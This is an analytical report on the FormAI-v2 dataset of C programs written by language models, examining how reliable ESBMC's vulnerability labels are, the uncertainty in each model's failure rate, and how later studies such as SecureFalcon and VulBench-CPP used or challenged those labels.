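ESBMC can give different verdicts on the same program even with the same settings, because a slower or busier computer gets less done before the time limit. In *The Illusion of Safety*, two runs with the same configuration gave different verdicts on 537 of 8,918 programs. If someone repeated the FormAI-v2 run, some verdicts would probably change between "unknown" and the others.

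### How many programs could be faulty?

ESBMC reached a verdict on about 70% of the programs in FormAI-v2. Of all the programs, 62.07% failed verification and 8.27% passed. ESBMC ran out of time on the rest or could not process them. If every verdict is right, between 62.07% and 91.73% of the programs violate the checked rules. The share would be 91.73% only if every undecided program were faulty.

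The same calculation gives a range for each model:

| Model | Failed (lowest possible share) | Successful | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.01% | 11.62% | 88.38% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.07% | 7.29% | 92.71% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.91% | 9.49% | 90.51% |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.16% | 10.28% | 89.72% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.08% | 8.36% | 91.64% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.07% | 6.48% | 93.52% |
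| GPT-4o-mini | 57.14% | 4.23% | 95.77% |
| Code Llama 13B | 52.71% | 15.48% | 84.52% |
| Llama2-13B | 51.30% | 12.36% | 87.64% |

Any rate of faulty programs between 67.01% and 84.52% is possible for all nine models, so these verdicts alone cannot prove that one model has a lower rate than another.

For example, whether GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-7B wrote the higher proportion of faulty programs depends on the programs that ESBMC left undecided, which were 39% of GPT-4o-mini's and 21% of Gemma-7B's. If the same share of undecided programs is faulty for both models, GPT-4o-mini is worse only if that share exceeds about 57%.

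The real share of faulty programs is unknown. Among the programs that ESBMC decided, 93% of GPT-4o-mini's and 85% of Gemma-7B's failed. GPT-4o-mini would do much worse than Gemma-7B if the undecided programs were faulty at the same rates, but they are probably faulty less often, because ESBMC can report "failed" after finding one violation but must complete its search to report "successful".

When the team raised the time limit for k-induction from one second to 30 in the GPT-4 trial, the number of unknown programs fell by 132, while failures rose by 112 and successes by 20. This suggests that many programs ESBMC cannot decide quickly are faulty. The same may not be true of programs still undecided after 500 seconds, since they include correct programs that k-induction cannot prove.

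Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, concluding that there is no clear winner and that further verification could put other models in the lead. They suggest that violations per line may be the fairest measure, since longer programs offer more chances for error. GPT-4o-mini does best on this measure, with 0.0165 violations per line against 0.0437 for Gemma-7B. But the published averages suggest that the line counts include undecided programs. These add lines but no violations, so this measure also favours the model whose code ESBMC most often failed to finish checking.

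### Flaws that ESBMC does not look for

ESBMC cannot detect a flaw that breaks none of its rules, even with unlimited time. Tihanyi and colleagues list several such flaws, including SQL injection, command injection and weak cryptography. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a database treats as part of a command. A C program can copy that text into a query without overflowing a buffer or misusing a pointer, so ESBMC may find nothing wrong. Command injection works the same way, except that the operating system runs the attacker's text.

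The team explains that these flaws are hard to express as a formula because the formula would have to describe how a database or web browser interprets every possible input. ESBMC can also miss weak cryptography because it has no general rule for how hard encryption should be to break. A program that "encrypts" a message by moving each letter three places along the alphabet may still handle memory and arithmetic perfectly.

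ESBMC also does not detect design flaws or semantic errors on its own. In these cases, the program runs safely but does the wrong thing. A banking program might let any user withdraw money from any account, or a sorting program might put numbers in the wrong order. ESBMC can check such requirements if a programmer writes them into the code as assertions, but the FormAI prompts did not include instructions to add any.

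The 33 kinds of error in FormAI-v2 correspond to only six of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in the 2023 CWE ranking. Tihanyi and colleagues call the others, such as SQL injection and faulty authentication, irrelevant to their C programs. This is doubtful, because some programs in the first FormAI collection use the database libraries SQLite and MySQL, and others use the cryptography library OpenSSL. Only about 2% of that collection, or more than 2,200 programs, needs any external library, but the team used the same prompt for FormAI-v2.

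The maximum of 91.73% therefore applies only to the errors that ESBMC checks for. The share of programs with any kind of flaw could be higher, since a "successful" program may still be open to command injection. Tihanyi and colleagues at one point call the 25,674 successful programs "verified as secure", but elsewhere they warn that these programs may contain other vulnerabilities. They recommend using the collection to train detectors only for the kinds of flaw that ESBMC can find.

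## How have other researchers used and challenged the labels?

A vulnerability detector trained on FormAI learns to predict ESBMC's verdicts, including any wrong ones. In *SecureFalcon*, Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023), among them Tihanyi and Cordeiro, trained such a detector on the first collection. They wanted something faster than ESBMC, which had needed more than seven hours for a short program with two nested loops of a million passes each. SecureFalcon, a language model with only 121 million parameters, classifies a piece of code in about 0.6 seconds.

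SecureFalcon agreed with ESBMC's label on 94% of the FormAI test entries. A detector that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 77%, because that share of the entries was labeled vulnerable. A random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 91%. Ferrag and colleagues infer that surface features such as keywords may be enough to predict FormAI's labels. One such keyword could be scanf, since buffer overflows on scanf are almost five times as common in their data as the next most common kind of violation.

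SecureFalcon's high scores may also reflect overlap between its training and test sets. FormAI lists each violation separately, so a program with four violations has four entries. The researchers reported 55,374 vulnerable entries for training and 15,533 for testing after removing repeats, a total of 70,907, but FormAI has only 57,389 vulnerable programs. If each entry is a whole program, as the average length of 272 words suggests, and no program appears twice in the same set, then at least 13,518 of the test programs were also in the training set. SecureFalcon could have labelled those programs correctly by memorising them rather than detecting their flaws.

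FormAI has no code from real projects and no labels for flaws such as SQL injection, so the team also trained SecureFalcon on six older datasets combined. One of them was Draper, which the FormAI papers use as their main example of weak labelling.

### How later papers describe the labels

Citations of FormAI-v2's 62% figure can omit the conditions behind it. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) write that at least 62% of the C code from nine "state-of-the-art" models was vulnerable. They keep the "at least" but do not mention ESBMC or how broadly the FormAI team defines a vulnerability. A reader in 2026 might also think the figure describes current models, but the nine included older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B.

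Two surveys introduce other errors. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) calls FormAI's programs "formally verified", which normally means proved correct, but ESBMC found violations in more than half of them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) gives FormAI's size as 246,549 programs and the vulnerable share as 80.2%. Both figures come from counting each of the 197,800 violations as a separate program and adding them to the 48,749 programs without a violation. Among the programs that ESBMC classified, the vulnerable share is 54%.

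The same review groups FormAI's labels with those of static analysers as "tool-created", and notes that critics often fault such tools for false positives. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) grade labels by the evidence behind them. They call a label "verified" only if a person has reviewed it or running the program has confirmed it, and "tool-derived" if it rests on a static analyser's unchecked output.

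Nong and colleagues' scheme has no separate class for formal verifiers, and FormAI fits neither of these two classes well. A counterexample is stronger evidence than most static analysers supply. But Tihanyi and colleagues do not report systematically reviewing the counterexamples or running the programs on the counterexamples' inputs, so the labels do not meet the scheme's requirements for "verified".

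### Do sanitizers find the same errors?

Few researchers have directly criticized FormAI's labels. The most informative outside test of ESBMC on AI-written code is *The Illusion of Safety*, by Saif Mahmud and colleagues at two American universities, none of whom worked on FormAI. It uses different programs, so it tests the method but not FormAI's labels.

The researchers gave 851 programming-contest tasks to Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, three models with downloadable weights. They collected up to three C++ programs per model for each task, 7,223 in all, and added 1,695 human solutions that the contests had accepted to form a collection named VulBench-CPP. They checked every program with two static analysers and ESBMC. If a program compiled and its task had public tests, they also ran it with sanitizers enabled.

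At first, ESBMC could not parse 56.5% of the programs, mostly because many contest programmers include a header file called bits/stdc++.h, which loads the whole standard library and conflicts with ESBMC's own models of it. The header appears in 84% of the human programs and none of Gemma's. The researchers replaced it and made two smaller edits that did not change what the programs do, which cut the parsing failures to 26.0%. ESBMC then reached a verdict on 39.9% of the programs and timed out on most of the rest. FormAI-v2 had far fewer parsing failures, with only 2.67% of its programs in the "error" class.

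Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers reported an error in 657 and ESBMC in 1,280, but both reported one in only 120. ESBMC alone flagged 1,160 programs, and the sanitizers alone flagged 537. Of those 537, ESBMC had passed only 99, timed out on 290 and been unable to process the other 148.

The published counts also show how often the sanitizers found an error after each ESBMC verdict:

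| ESBMC verdict | Programs | With a sanitizer error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1,280 | 120 | 9.4% |
| Successful | 882 | 99 | 11.2% |
| No verdict | 2,800 | 438 | 15.6% |

Programs that failed ESBMC's check were no more likely to cause a sanitizer error than programs that passed it. Programs without a verdict had the highest rate of sanitizer errors. This makes it more plausible that many of FormAI's undecided programs are faulty, although C++ contest solutions are only a rough guide to FormAI's C programs.

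### Why the disagreement is not an error rate

An error rate requires a known right answer for each program, and neither tool provides one. A sanitizer detects only errors that occur in the tests someone runs, while ESBMC also checks inputs that the contest rules exclude. A task may limit a number to a certain range, so a good solution need not check it, but ESBMC's analysis does not include that limit. This matters most for arithmetic, and 1,261 of the 2,058 programs that failed ESBMC's check had an overflow.

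Mahmud and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma's solution to a task called "Bear and Raspberry". The program reads a count, n, and later calculates n − 1. ESBMC sets n to the smallest possible integer, so the subtraction overflows. The contest excludes that input, so no test could have revealed the error.

The example has a further problem, which the paper does not mention. Before the subtraction, the printed code creates a vector (a resizable C++ array) with n elements. If n is negative, C++ converts it into a positive size too large for any vector, so the real program would stop with an exception before reaching the subtraction. ESBMC's model of the vector evidently does not reproduce this. The reported overflow is therefore a false positive even for someone who wants the program to handle every input.

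Some of the sanitizers' 1,160 misses are probably real errors that the tests did not trigger, and others are errors that could never occur in the contest or at all. The researchers did not measure how many belong to each group.

### Is AI-written code worse than human code?

The sanitizers found errors in 9.3% of the AI-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. With ESBMC, the human programs did slightly worse. Among the programs that ESBMC decided, 60.1% of the human ones failed, compared with 56.9% of the AI-written ones.

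Mahmud and colleagues then compared the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error) in AI-written and human-written programs. They adjusted for the similarity between solutions to the same task and, in the sanitizer comparison, for the number of tests each program passed. AI-written programs had 2.15 times the odds of a sanitizer error that human-written programs had, but 0.75 times the odds of failing ESBMC's check.

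The researchers treat the ESBMC result as merely descriptive, because ESBMC reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs but only 33% to 39% of each model's. The sanitizer result is firmer, but only 19% of the AI-written programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones. Among the programs that passed, sanitizer errors were more common in human code, at 3.6% against 1.8%, though these rates rest on just 27 human and 14 AI-written programs with errors.

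The researchers conclude that a high failure rate in FormAI "says little about AI-specific risk", since human programs fail ESBMC's check at least as often as AI-written ones. This is a fair criticism of how people may read the 62% figure, because FormAI contains no human programs and so cannot show whether a person given the same prompts would have done better.

VulBench-CPP provides less evidence on whether FormAI's individual labels are correct. Null-pointer dereferences make up more than a third of FormAI-v2's violations but affected only 112 of the 2,058 programs that failed in VulBench-CPP. The comparison therefore hardly tests the labels that may depend on a failed memory allocation. The researchers also used a fixed loop bound of ten, while the FormAI-v2 team used k-induction.

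### Other collections that use formal methods

In *All Artificial, Less Intelligence* (2024), Gadde, Kumar and colleagues at the chip maker Infineon applied FormAI's approach to hardware. They had four language models write 60,000 circuit designs in SystemVerilog and called the collection ReFormAI. Their prompts repeat FormAI's instructions to be creative and not to apologise. They found weaknesses in about 60% of the designs.

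Other researchers criticise FormAI for relying on a bounded model checker, though they add that a carefully chosen bound can amount to a full proof. The criticism was fair for the first collection, the only one available at the time, but it applies only to programs in which ESBMC found no vulnerabilities.

Gadde and colleagues also checked for a different kind of flaw. They wrote rules to suit their 30 design tasks and ten chosen hardware weaknesses, whereas ESBMC applied the same general rules to every FormAI program. One task was to design a circuit with a reserved register, which outsiders should not be able to use. GPT-3.5 wrote one version that returns zero when someone reads this register and another that reveals its contents. A general rule about memory or arithmetic would not distinguish them. However, people have to write the tailored rules, and the researchers acknowledge that a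 faulty rule can produce a false result.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) use the word "proven" for much weaker evidence. They founded Cobalt AI and used its tool, COBALT, to check 3,500 pieces of code from seven models. It flagged 55.8%. They call 1,055 findings "formally proven" because the SMT solver Z3 found values that cause an error. The remaining findings rest on pattern matching alone.

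COBALT searches the program's text for suspicious expressions, such as a memory request for n integers with no check on the size of n, whereas ESBMC translates the whole program into a formula. COBALT then uses Z3 to check whether n times four can exceed the largest 32-bit number. Z3 can return n = 2³⁰ + 1, for which the product wraps around to four bytes, enough for only one integer. But COBALT's formula lets n take any value, so this result doesn't show that the program can reach that line with such an n. Also, C would do this multiplication with 64-bit numbers on an ordinary 64-bit computer, so the product would not wrap around.

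Blain and Noiseux tried to build working demonstrations for only seven selected findings, and six succeeded. They compared COBALT with six static analysers, but not with ESBMC or CBMC.

ReFormAI, COBALT and both ESBMC studies of AI-written code report failure rates of around 60%. These similar rates do not confirm one another, because the studies cover different languages, tasks and kinds of flaw, and leave out undecided programs in different ways.

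### The team's ties to ESBMC

Much of the favourable evidence about ESBMC's labels comes from people connected with the tool. They include Cordeiro, its lead developer, and Tihanyi, who has co-written a competition paper about it. Both contributed to *SecureFalcon*, CASTLE and the FormAI papers.

In their survey of ESBMC, Dantas and colleagues, including Cordeiro, cite another survey that compares ESBMC with other ways of finding vulnerabilities. They warn that the other survey's assessment is "not fully independent" because Cordeiro co-wrote it too. The same caution applies to the FormAI papers' argument that ESBMC's labels are better than those of static analysers.

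These ties do not make any particular label wrong. The team openly reported the bugs it found in ESBMC, and outsiders can repeat the checks because the tool is open source.

Independence matters more when a claim goes beyond the data. Dantas and colleagues say a key finding of FormAI is that AI-written code has similar kinds of defects to human code, but FormAI contains no human code for comparison. VulBench-CPP includes human code, and the sanitizers found signed integer overflows about eight times as often in its AI-written programs as in its human-written ones, and overflows of dynamically allocated buffers about ten times as often.
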